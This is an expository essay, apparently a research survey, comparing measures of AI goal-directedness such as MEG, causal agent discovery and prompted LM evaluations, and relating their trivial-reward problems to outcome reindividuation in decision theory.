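$$U_S(s) = \sum_t P(t \mid s)\, U_T(t).$$

Because of the screening, the probabilities $P(t \mid s)$ do not depend on the policy. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under $U_S$ as under $U_T$, so the two functions lead to the same family of model policies. Every model available for $T$ is also available for $S$, so the best model for $S$ predicts the system at least as well as the best model for $T$.

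A set of variables $S$ that screens off the target variable may predict behavior better than the target does, because other utility functions on $S$ can fit more closely. In the example with cheese behind 19 of 20 doors, the door screens off the cheese. The mouse that always takes door 7 scored 0.05 for the cheese but 3.0 for the door.

The screening condition explains why the first table has a 0 beside a 0.69 in its top row. The move alone does not screen off the cheese, because the chance that a left move leads to cheese depends on the mouse's policy. A left move always leads to cheese if the mouse goes left only when the cheese is there, but only half the time if the mouse always goes left. The condition holds once the target also includes the cheese's side, and no score in the last column is lower than the corresponding score in the first. In general, a system's goal may require an intermediate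 variable to take different values in different circumstances, and the system then need not look goal-directed towards that variable.

MacDermott and colleagues call the intermediate targets "pseudo-terminal goals", because the measure does not distinguish them from goals the system pursues for their own sake. They see this as useful in practice. An agent that is goal-directed towards next week's variables must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's, so an observer need not wait a week for evidence. This is guaranteed only if tomorrow's variables include everything through which today's decision affects next week's.

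The theorem also shows that we cannot choose a target by maximizing the score. Moving the target closer to the decision raises the score or leaves it the same, and if we keep moving it closer we reach the action and its circumstances, where every deterministic policy scores the maximum. High scores on distant targets are still more informative than high scores on near ones, because a system must score at least as high on any variables that screen the distant target off from the decision. A high score on a near target gives no such guarantee, since a mouse can score 3.0 on a door and almost nothing on the cheese. This fits Wentworth's preference for placing value far away in time.

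### Goals named after the fact

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor of eleven squares, with a charger at the right end and nothing at the left end. The robot was trained to reach the charger, but the training went wrong, and it now always chooses "left". It reaches the left end after five steps and pushes against the wall for five more.

An analyst who had fixed the target variable in advance as whether the robot is at the charger after each move would give the robot a low score. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves, 912 never reach the charger. The best model for avoiding the charger makes all 912 equally likely, so the robot scores $\ln(1024/912)$, about 0.12 out of a possible 6.9. An analyst who watches the robot first might instead choose whether it is in the corner. Only one sequence reaches the corner after five moves and stays there, so the robot gets the full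 6.9, and the analyst reports that it wants to be in the corner.

If the analyst would have named whichever of the eleven squares the robot ended up in, a fair correction for that freedom of choice divides the evidence by at most eleven, from a factor of 1,024 to about 93. This is still strong evidence against random behaviour, which is correct because the robot is not behaving randomly. But the record doesn't show whether the robot has the corner as its goal or is stuck there. Naming the charger in advance prevents us from mistaking a stuck robot for a goal-directed one only because few people would think of naming the corner.

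The protection is weaker if the analyst names a variable with many values. If they name the robot's position in advance but don't specify which position, MEG searches over every utility function on positions, including one that rewards only the corner, and the stuck robot gets 6.9 again. The CliffWorld experiment used the current square as its target variable, so a policy stuck in one corner could score high there too, even with the variable fixed in advance. Fixing the variables excludes goals about other things, such as the system's own moves, but it still allows strange goals about the chosen variables.

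A target suggested by one set of data counts as named in advance when it is tested on fresh data. Once the analyst has named the corner as the target, they can build a mirror image of the corridor, with the corner on the right, and run the robot there. The robot goes left again and scores 0.12 for the corner.

The mirrored corridor can also mislead, because the charger is now on the left. The robot that always goes left reaches it as fast as possible and scores 6.9 for that goal, even though the analyst named the goal before anyone saw the robot move. So one layout is not enough, even when the target is fixed in advance. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the cheese only because the cheese is on either side equally often. If the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score 0.69.

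MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate "true" goals, which keep predicting behaviour under distributional shift (a change in the situations a system meets), from spurious ones, which happened to fit in the original setting. They leave this to future work.

### Targets that nobody named

The opposite error is a low score for a system whose real target is missing from the list. The mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the cheese, but it may still have a goal. If there is a heater on the left, the mouse may be seeking warmth, and it scores 0.69 when the target is the square it lands on. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can be misleadingly low if a policy pursues a variable that nobody thought to measure.

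A relevant target variable can also be too coarse. Suppose 19 of the 20 doors have cheese behind them, but only one has Stilton, and the mouse always goes to the Stilton. Its goal-directedness score is 0.05 if the target variable is whether there is cheese, and 3.0 if it is the kind of cheese.

Adding variables to the list never lowers the score, so a longer and more detailed list reduces the risk of scoring a policy too low. But a longer list is also more likely to contain the actions and their circumstances, or enough information to reconstruct them, and then every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. Reducing the first risk therefore increases the second, and the formula does not determine when to stop adding variables.

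MacDermott and colleagues hope to eventually let the utility function range over a neural network's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally. This might uncover targets that nobody would have named, but it might also let every policy count as goal-directed again, since hidden states can contain traces of both the situation and the system's moves. They suggest that an analyst who could reverse-engineer the network's algorithm might be able to identify the variables it pursues, and that the result might hold up when the situation changes. They consider this ambitious and regard measures based on behaviour as more practical for now.

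### Finding the target by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead uses experiments to find the target. It counts as agents those systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

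In one example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$.

The experimenter changes one part of this world at a time and lets the mouse learn about the change. If the cheese is now on the right with probability 0.1, a mouse that wants cheese switches to the left. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, it also switches. So the mouse's rule responds both to where the cheese is likely to be and to how the ice works.

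To find out which variables the mouse cares about for their own sake, the experimenter cuts links between variables. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a cheese-seeking mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that position was only a means. Nothing in the model depends on getting the cheese, so there is no later effect to cut, and the mouse still responds to the cheese's location. That response disappears only if the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. The algorithm runs these tests on every pair of variables, then marks the mouse's move as a decision and the cheese as a utility.

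The method never fits a reward to the behaviour, so a copied reward cannot arise. The mouse that always goes left behaves the same when the cheese moves, and the robot in the corridor behaves the same when the charger moves, so the method counts neither as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that the compression approach of Orseau and colleagues can wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because it is based only on a system's actual behaviour. They add that when a system makes just one choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short for any goal to compress.

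However, the method excludes a lot. A thermostat would not change if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Likewise, a policy from reinforcement learning usually stays the same after training, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but, in general, not the policy it produces. By this standard, none of the four policies in the two-state world is an agent, including "seek A". A researcher who has only finished policies, and wants to know how goal-directed they are, gets the same answer for nearly all of them. Kenton and colleagues accept that considering the creation process may be inconvenient, but they regard it as an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness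 from that process.

The method also needs someone to label which variables are mechanisms. Each ordinary variable has a mechanism variable that sets how it depends on its causes. The probability of slipping is the mechanism for the mouse's position, and the mouse's decision rule is the mechanism for its move. MacDermott and colleagues object that the theory does not define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse and its cheese with or without these labels, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them.

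*Discovering Agents* offers a concrete way to distinguish mechanisms from ordinary variables. Suppose an experimenter puts a mouse into the same world repeatedly, and the mouse can learn only from earlier rounds. A change that lasts through all the rounds is a change to a mechanism, and one that affects a single round is a change to an ordinary variable. This rule is usable for a laboratory mouse, but it is less clear how to apply it to a system that learns continuously, because someone first has to decide what counts as a round.

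MEG requires the analyst to choose the decision and target variables. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm instead requires the analyst to separate mechanisms from ordinary variables and to be able to change the mechanisms, and the system must be able to learn about each change. Their proof that the algorithm finds the right agents also assumes that every agent maximises expected utility after every intervention. A clumsy mouse breaks this assumption, but MEG can still measure its degree of goal-directedness.

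### Telling the system what to want

Testers of language models can state the goal in the prompt, so they do not have to search over utility functions. Choosing a single reward before the test is the strictest form of fixing the target in advance, because a policy gets no credit for achieving anything else.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* prompts GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible while avoiding walls. The model sees the whole grid as text and chooses one move at a time. The researchers used five grid sizes, with sides of 7 to 15 squares, and six wall densities, from open floors to mazes without loops. For each of the 30 combinations, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. They stopped a run when it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest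 path.

The share of optimal moves was 97.3% on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Across densities, it fell from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the mazes, where random moves would also do worse.

The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, then compared each grid with its altered version. They found no significant differences. This test might not expose a device like the stuck robot, which does well only when the goal is on one side. If the original grids had goals on the left as often as on the right, a model that always moved right would gain on some reflected grids what it lost on others, and the average would not change. The tested model's high accuracy is better evidence that it is not such a device.

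Two of their grids come close to the link-cutting test. In one, a locked door blocks the way to the goal, and GPT-OSS-20B collected the key in every run. The other has a key but no door, so an agent that pursued the key only as a means would ignore it. The model mostly did, but it took the key in 17% of runs, which suggests some tendency to collect the key that the instruction does not explain.

The researchers then considered that a move that is wrong on the real grid might be right on the model's own, inaccurate map of it. They computed the best moves on the map that their probes had recovered, and on average 57.9% of the wrong moves were right on that map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but they again give no comparison with chance. Random moves would also often lead towards the goal's incorrect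 position on the recovered map.

They also allowed for uncertainty by considering up to ten candidate positions for the model and for the goal, and found that this explained more of its moves. But if a move counts as optimal whenever it suits one of the candidates, the share of optimal moves cannot fall as candidates are added, whatever the agent. The instruction had fixed the goal, and allowing several candidates made it flexible again, which is a small version of the problem with searching for a reward.

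Everitt and colleagues also state the goal in the prompt. Besides building a two-block tower, models had to divide three to five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, the models knew the heights and only had to name the best arrangement. In another, they had to build it while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an unrelated Wikipedia passage. In the hardest version, they also had to measure the blocks first. The block heights vary from run to run, so a model that always stacked the same two blocks would score about 0 on the two-block task, like the mouse that always goes left.

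The eight models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But the score also depends on how the prompt presents the goal. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the two-block tower when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer did not matter. Even with encouragement, its performance remained far below what its measured abilities would allow.

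A low score on such a test could mean that a model lacks goals or that it has other goals. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and then built a suboptimal tower without doing so. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assess only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could conflict with careful measuring. A model that strongly pursues brevity would then seem only weakly committed to building a good tower. Everitt and colleagues compare this with people and animals, who always weigh an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy.

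Everitt and colleagues also measured persistence by counting how many times a model measures a block when its whole task is to estimate the block's height. A model that measures more seems more motivated. But some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same action, and the count does not distinguish this from persistence. They therefore reported the median number of measurements instead of the mean, so that a few runs with loops would not dominate the result.

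## Which of these restrictions are principled

Each restriction classifies some examples sensibly, partly because its designers knew which answers they wanted. Anyone who already believes that "seek A" has a goal and "always move" does not can find a rule that separates the two. If nothing else supports the rule, there is little reason to trust it on an unfamiliar system.

### Four tests

We should be able to state a restriction without looking at the policy under test. Suppose a designer deletes rewards that are merely copied from the policy whenever they turn up. The reward alone doesn't show whether it is a copy. A reward for moving is a copy if a device presses "move" whatever happens, but an ordinary goal if a person walks up and down for exercise. The designer would have to decide case by case, which is the decision the measure was supposed to settle.

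A restriction should also keep the score the same when only the description of the environment changes. An analyst may rename the actions, split a state in two by a detail that makes no difference, add a record to the state, or write the rewards in another language. None of these changes affects the system or its surroundings.

The guard should not exclude clear cases of goals, such as the watchman who wants neither of his rooms to go unvisited for long.

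Finally, a restriction should have a justification apart from its verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* quotes Richard Jeffrey defending an axiom in his theory of rational preference by its results: "The axiom is there because we need it." He adds that our prior belief in the result we want to deduce justifies the axiom. The encyclopedia then offers an independent argument for it, so a rule adopted for its results may turn out to have another justification. Until someone finds one, the rule cannot settle a disputed case, because its verdict on that case is part of what would have to justify it.

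| Guard | Stated without the policy | Survives redescription | Keeps clear goals | Reason apart from its verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting copied rewards by hand | No | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison with random behaviour | Yes | Not if an action is split | Yes, but easy goals score low | Yes |
| Rewards on the current state only | Yes | Not if the state records actions | No | For leaving out actions, but not for leaving out the past |
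| Rewards drawn at random | Yes | No | Mostly | For averaging, but not for the distribution |
| Preference for sparse rewards | Yes | No | Mostly | Only as a stand-in for simplicity |
| Penalty on complex rewards | Yes | Only in large environments | Mostly, but complicated goals lose | Yes |
| Target variables fixed in advance | Yes | Not if a variable gets finer | Only goals about named variables | For fixing them early, but not for the choice |

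Every restriction that designers can state in advance fails under some redescription, as earlier examples show for several of them. A reward that depends only on the current state can still reward movement if that state records the last action, and a finer description of the cheese raised a mouse's score from 0.05 to 3.0.

The random baseline depends on how the analyst counts actions, although renaming actions or splitting states does not affect it. Suppose cheese always lies to the left and a mouse tosses a coin to choose a side, which gives it a MEG score of 0. The analyst then lists two ways of going left, leading with one front paw or the other, and one way of going right. Choosing uniformly among the three actions now means going left two thirds of the time. The same mouse therefore gets less cheese than chance and scores 0.06 for avoiding it. Over 100 decisions, its behaviour would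 be about 360 times as likely for a mouse that dislikes cheese as for one choosing uniformly among the three actions.

Measures that draw rewards at random are even more sensitive to how the states are described. When each place in the two-state world had a random reward, the two seekers scored 2 and "always move" scored 0. If the state also records the last action, there are four states and 16 policies, and a random reward for "in A after moving" works as a random reward for the move itself. With a discount factor near 1, the seekers then score about 5.7 and "always move" about 4.7, so a device that presses one button scores almost as high as a system that seeks a place.

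It is fair to object that the redescription test is too strict about changes to the state, because some of them are not harmless. Adding a record of the last action to the state makes no difference to a system that cares only about places, but it does to one that cares about moving. We can call such a change harmless only if we already have a view about what the system might care about. The objection does not hold for the mouse's paws or the choice of programming language.

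Most of these restrictions are partly principled. A measure needs some baseline, because evidence for a goal has to be evidence against something else, but this does not justify a baseline that is uniform over whatever actions the analyst listed. Similarly, a hypothesis that allows many goals should spread its weight over them, which justifies averaging but not the assumption that rewards are independent and lie between −1 and 1.

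### Which trivial rewards each guard stops

A guard stops a trivial reward if it prevents that reward from giving a policy a high score. The next table covers the zero reward, a reward copied from the policy's actions, a reward defined on sequences of states, and a goal that an analyst names after watching the system. The table applies to settings where states do not record actions.

| Guard | Zero reward | Policy-copying reward | Reward on state sequences | Goal named after the fact |
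| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison with random behaviour | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rewards on the current state only | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rewards drawn at random | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Discounts it |
| Preference for sparse rewards | No | Barely | Barely | No |
| Penalty on complex rewards | No | Unless the policy is simple | Unless the sequence is simple | Discounts it |
| Target variables fixed in advance | No | Unless they reveal the actions | Not if they cover several steps | Unless it concerns a named variable |

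Random draws come closest to stopping all four. But they still give "always move" a score above 1 when the rewards are on transitions, because that policy is optimal for many rewards that weren't derived from it.

The entry on target variables and state sequences follows from how MacDermott and colleagues define the score, which covers every joint utility function on the named variables. If the analyst names the system's position at each of ten steps, some utility function rewards only one exact sequence of positions, and that sequence can reveal every move.

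For example, naming the corner where the robot is stuck in the eleven-square corridor takes $\log_2 11 \approx 3.5$ bits. A penalty that halves a reward's weight for each bit therefore divides the evidence by eleven, the same correction as for an analyst who could have named any of the squares. This lowers the robot's score from 6.9 to about 4.5, which is still high.

No single guard in the table stops all four, but several combinations do.

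The simplest combination is a random baseline with one reward fixed in advance. A reward chosen before the test cannot be a copy of the policy or be fitted afterwards to what it did, and the baseline prevents a policy from counting as goal-directed just because the reward is zero everywhere or easy to obtain. People who test language models already do this. However, the measure finds only goals that somebody thought of, so it can miss the unintended goals that worry some researchers.

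A second combination searches over rewards on the current state, compares the policy with chance and penalizes each reward by the number of bits needed to name the rewarded states. Averaging over random state rewards has a similar effect. Either version can detect an unexpected goal, as long as it is a place or condition to reach or avoid. But neither detects the watchman's goal, and both fail if the states record what the system did.

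The third option puts no limit on what a reward may depend on. It counts the bits needed to describe the reward and replaces the coin toss with a stronger baseline, the shortest direct description of the policy. Neither the zero reward nor a copied reward then saves any bits. For the stuck robot, describing the corner as its goal takes 3.5 bits and the rule "always left" takes 1, so the rule is the shorter description. But the same is true of a robot that really does want the charger at the right end of the corridor, because "always right" takes 1 bit and the charger takes 3.5. In environments small enough to check by hand, this option classifies nearly every policy as a device, and the choice of language matters most.

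### The case from prediction

Which restriction is worth its drawbacks depends partly on what a goal is. According to Dennett's intentional stance, we credit a system with goals because this helps us predict it. His *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it is to have a belief. On the first, it is like having a virus, a matter of internal fact that outsiders can only guess at, while on the second it is more like having style or talent, which depends on interpretation. Dennett draws on both, holding that beliefs are objective but that only someone who takes the intentional stance can discern them.

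The best argument for this position concerns patterns that survive changes in detail. The university course page *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which a Martian predicts events by charting physical paths, while an Earthling predicts them from people's beliefs and desires. The Earthling's success would seem miraculous to anyone without that method. Dennett writes that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor" and absorb physical variations that might as well be random.

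This favours complexity penalties. A goal that absorbs variation has a short description because it leaves out how the system gets there, yet it still predicts where the system ends up. A copied reward absorbs no variation, since it must change whenever the behaviour does. MEG also starts from Dennett, but MacDermott and colleagues use Occam's razor only to justify picking the most random model policy, and they allow the utility function to be arbitrarily complex. If we talk about goals because they help us predict behaviour, Occam's razor should apply to the utility function too.

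One reply is that a short description is not enough, since a reward for moving right is short and perfectly predicts a device that always goes right. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many different ways, set off by different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just this range of behaviour. The goal unifies the behaviour, so mentioning it gives us a kind of understanding that the mechanism cannot. Dennett is willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, but one mechanism already covers everything a thermostat does. The unity condition gives a reason for comparing a reward with a direct description of the policy, and this reason doesn't depend on how we classify robots in corridors.

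Another reply is that predictive success depends on who is predicting and in what language. Dennett's account of patterns answers this objection in rich environments, where changing the language changes a very large saving by only a fixed number of bits. It doesn't help in the two-state world, where specifying one of the four policies takes only two bits and there is nothing for a pattern to compress. A defender of the intentional stance can accept this and say that there may be no fact about whether "always move" has a goal. This position is coherent, but it means that the toy examples can show that a measure is inconsistent and cannot show that a complexity penalty is right.

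### The case from effects on the world

MacDermott and colleagues justify their own restriction differently. They say that pursuing a goal is about having a particular causal effect on the environment, a view they note is common in philosophy but not universal. If they are right, a reward for the system's own actions cannot be a goal, and excluding actions needs no further justification.

The argument is attractive because it is normally possible to fail at a goal. A mouse that wants cheese can go the wrong way, and it can try another way if somebody blocks the passage. A system whose goal is to press a button achieves it by pressing the button, so attempting the goal is the same as achieving it. Excluding actions from goals keeps the two separate.

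*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* argues that, to the extent that a system with inconsistent choices still looks like a utility maximiser, it must be pursuing mostly short-range objectives. On this view, a reward for moving is a real but short-sighted objective. Someone testing whether a system is steering towards a distant outcome can therefore leave such rewards out without denying that they are goals.

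One objection to restricting rewards to the world outside the agent is that people seem to have aims about their own conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that decision theorists can describe every outcome of an act as including the act's character, for example that the agent lied, and can distinguish the agent's own lies from other people's. Someone determined never to lie, whatever the consequences, has an aim that no reward on the rest of the world expresses. A supporter of the restriction can answer that this person is following a rule instead of pursuing a goal. This answer is plausible for lying but less so for a dancer trying to perform a sequence of steps perfectly.

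The other difficulty is that the argument about effects on the world doesn't justify limiting rewards to the current state. The watchman's goal is that no room goes unchecked for long, which is an effect on the world, so the argument gives no reason to exclude it. But his goal depends on the sequence of rooms he visits, and if rewards may depend on sequences, then in a deterministic world they can depend indirectly on actions, because the sequence can reveal which actions were taken. Limiting rewards to the current state prevents this, but it also excludes the watchman's goal.

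What counts as an action can also be unclear. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, a reward for raising a robot's arm is for an action if the system is the whole robot. If the system is only the controller, the arm is part of the environment, so the reward is for an effect on the world.

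### The case for the observer's choice

Abel and colleagues use such examples to argue that agency is relative to a frame, a set of commitments that an observer makes beforehand. They start from an account on which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice. The boundary can lie on either side of the stick, and whether a system originates its actions depends on which causal variables the observer models. A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires changing the response to the same input.

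Their examples for goals are a rock and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. One can say that the thermostat wants to set the temperature to 20°, and that the rock wants to roll downhill or to convince all observers that it is a rock. The zero reward fits every policy. Calling such goals meaningless requires an additional principle, such as simplicity or maximum entropy, and they regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

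Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion from Dennett. If a goal is only the best explanation anyone could give, several interpretations can be equally valid as long as each predicts well in its own context. They therefore treat a score as "just another observation" about a system and the framework used to model it. They also ask whether a mouse still counts as wanting cheese if it wants it tomorrow, or wants cheese with olives but not cheese alone. In general, they see no principled way to distinguish a goal described by $n$ propositions from one described by the same propositions and one more.

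The strongest support for this position is that the scores in earlier sections often changed with the description while the system stayed the same. But a score that depends on a choice need not be arbitrary. Speed depends on a frame of reference, and physicists still treat it as measurable because they know how to convert it from one frame to another. Some conversion rules exist for goal-directedness too, but they are much weaker because they give inequalities and bounds rather than exact values. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a score cannot fall when the analyst replaces the target with variables that screen it off from the decision, and translating between two programming languages changes description lengths by at most a fixed constant.

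An observer can miss a goal by choosing the wrong target variables, but for a given list of actions, no choice of targets can raise a MEG score above the ceiling minus the policy's entropy. A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8 can score at most 0.19 per decision, and a mouse that chooses by tossing a coin scores 0 for every target.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and say they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof. They also suggest, following Dennett, that one might select frames by their predictive or explanatory power. If that works, the choice of frame is not arbitrary, and their position becomes a version of the case from prediction. They leave open which selection principles are defensible.

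Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system makes goal attribution independent of the observer, because one goal can have many internal implementations and a goal need not be fully represented inside. A mouse that has learned to search for something yellow may in fact be after cheese. To test the idea, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, since sorting points into two classes is hardly pursuing a goal, and they acknowledge that the failure may be due to the probes. The mouse example is a better argument because it does not depend on how good the probes are.

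The two sides disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as heuristics if researchers state the assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings. For unfamiliar systems, they would prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations and look for features such as persistence, though someone would still have to decide what counts as persistence.

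### The same problem in decision theory

Philosophers of decision theory met this problem decades before anyone proposed MEG. Expected utility theory requires rational preferences to be transitive, so if you prefer A to B and B to C, you must prefer A to C. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells an example from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home.

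Maurice's preferences are circular, though they make some sense. We can remove the circle by splitting "home" into two outcomes, staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one. He then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and home with cowardice.

Broome noticed that this repair can remove any cycle of preferences, because we can always split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of how he feels about each pairing. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, his preferences are transitive. So if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, the transitivity axiom rules out nothing. This is the same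 step as adding the last action to the state so that "always move" becomes optimal.

Jeffrey's theory might seem to escape, because it gives the same advice however finely we divide the possibilities. It values a proposition $p$ as the average of the ways $p_i$ in which it can come true:

$$\mathrm{Des}(p) = \sum_i \mathrm{Des}(p_i)\, P(p_i \mid p).$$

MacDermott and colleagues use the same kind of average to carry a utility function from a distant target back to an earlier variable, and for a fixed utility function, splitting a state does not change the MEG score. But Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that this invariance does not resolve Maurice's case. Maurice can reply that "home" never captured his choice, and that he was evaluating home with cowardice and home without it all along. Similarly, a search over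 utility functions can give the two halves of a split state different values, which it could not do before the split.

Broome limits the splitting by counting two outcomes as separate if some difference between them could justify a preference, and as one outcome otherwise. Another version allows any split but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes without such a difference. Filipović explains that Broome calls such a difference a "justifier" and ties it to whether the difference changes how good the outcome is.

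Applying the principle requires a judgement about each case that the principle itself does not supply. Filipović thinks Maurice has a justifier if staying at home really would be cowardly. Mamou thinks the principle implies that Maurice's two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. Filipović also describes a variant in which Maurice would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. He finds it hard to say whether that feeling counts as a justifier and, if it does, why Herb's feelings about car makers should not.

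Broome's principle, applied to a goal-directedness measure, would determine how finely to describe the states. If A and B are two empty squares on a map, nobody has a reason to prefer being in A after moving to being in A after staying, so these count as the same state and the reward can no longer depend on whether the agent moved. If A and B are instead rooms in a museum, it matters whether somebody checked the other room recently, so the state should include a record of visits. This reason for giving the watchman a richer description doesn't depend on wanting him to count as goal-directed.

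A restriction based on Broome's principle still allows some rewards we might want to exclude. With the record of visited rooms included, a stone that sits in room A fits a reward for leaving B unvisited. To exclude that reward, we would have to go further than Broome's principle and judge which of the two outcomes it is rational to prefer, as well as whether they differ. The score would also depend on what the rooms are for, so a device that always moves could count as goal-directed in the museum but not on the empty map. Filipović expects any principle of this kind to depend on context, because it has to make claims about particular reasons.

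The larger problem is how the principle treats strange goals. Broome uses it to argue against a view that goes back to David Hume, who held that reason does not forbid someone to care more about a scratched finger than about the end of the world. Using the principle in a measure would mean rejecting Hume's view and giving a low score to a system that efficiently pursues something nobody could have a reason to want. That may be acceptable in a theory of rational choice, but researchers who want to detect unintended goals would miss the cases they most need to find.

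The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other responses, which resemble the positions on goal-directedness. One is to choose the description that best balances fit against simplicity, as a complexity penalty does. Another is to accept that the theory forbids nothing and use it only to organise what we know about a person's beliefs and desires, which is close to Rajcic and Søgaard's view of goals. Filipović would stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity does not bind people in every domain. Similarly, a designer could keep places as states and say that the measure does not apply to patrols.

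Mamou proposes first using a separate theory to describe the problem, including everything the agent cares about, and only then using decision theory to judge the agent's preferences. If one theory did both jobs, we could always excuse the agent by blaming the description. This supports fixing the target variables before scoring a policy. But an adviser can ask Maurice what he cares about, whereas someone measuring goal-directedness has to find out what the system cares about, if anything, and so cannot assume the answer at the start.

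James Dreier's answer may suit measures better than it suits decision theory. Dreier tests a split by asking about choices that could never occur, such as whether Maurice would prefer home to mountaineering if refusing the mountains were not cowardly. If he would, his preferences are consistent. Filipović objects that Herb could pass this test too, since we can suppose that he has the required preferences. With a robot or a program, we can build the second situation and see what the system does instead of supposing its preferences. However, a reward copied from its behaviour in both situations would fit whatever the system did, so the experiment is informative only if the analyst fixes the reward after the first situation and before the second.
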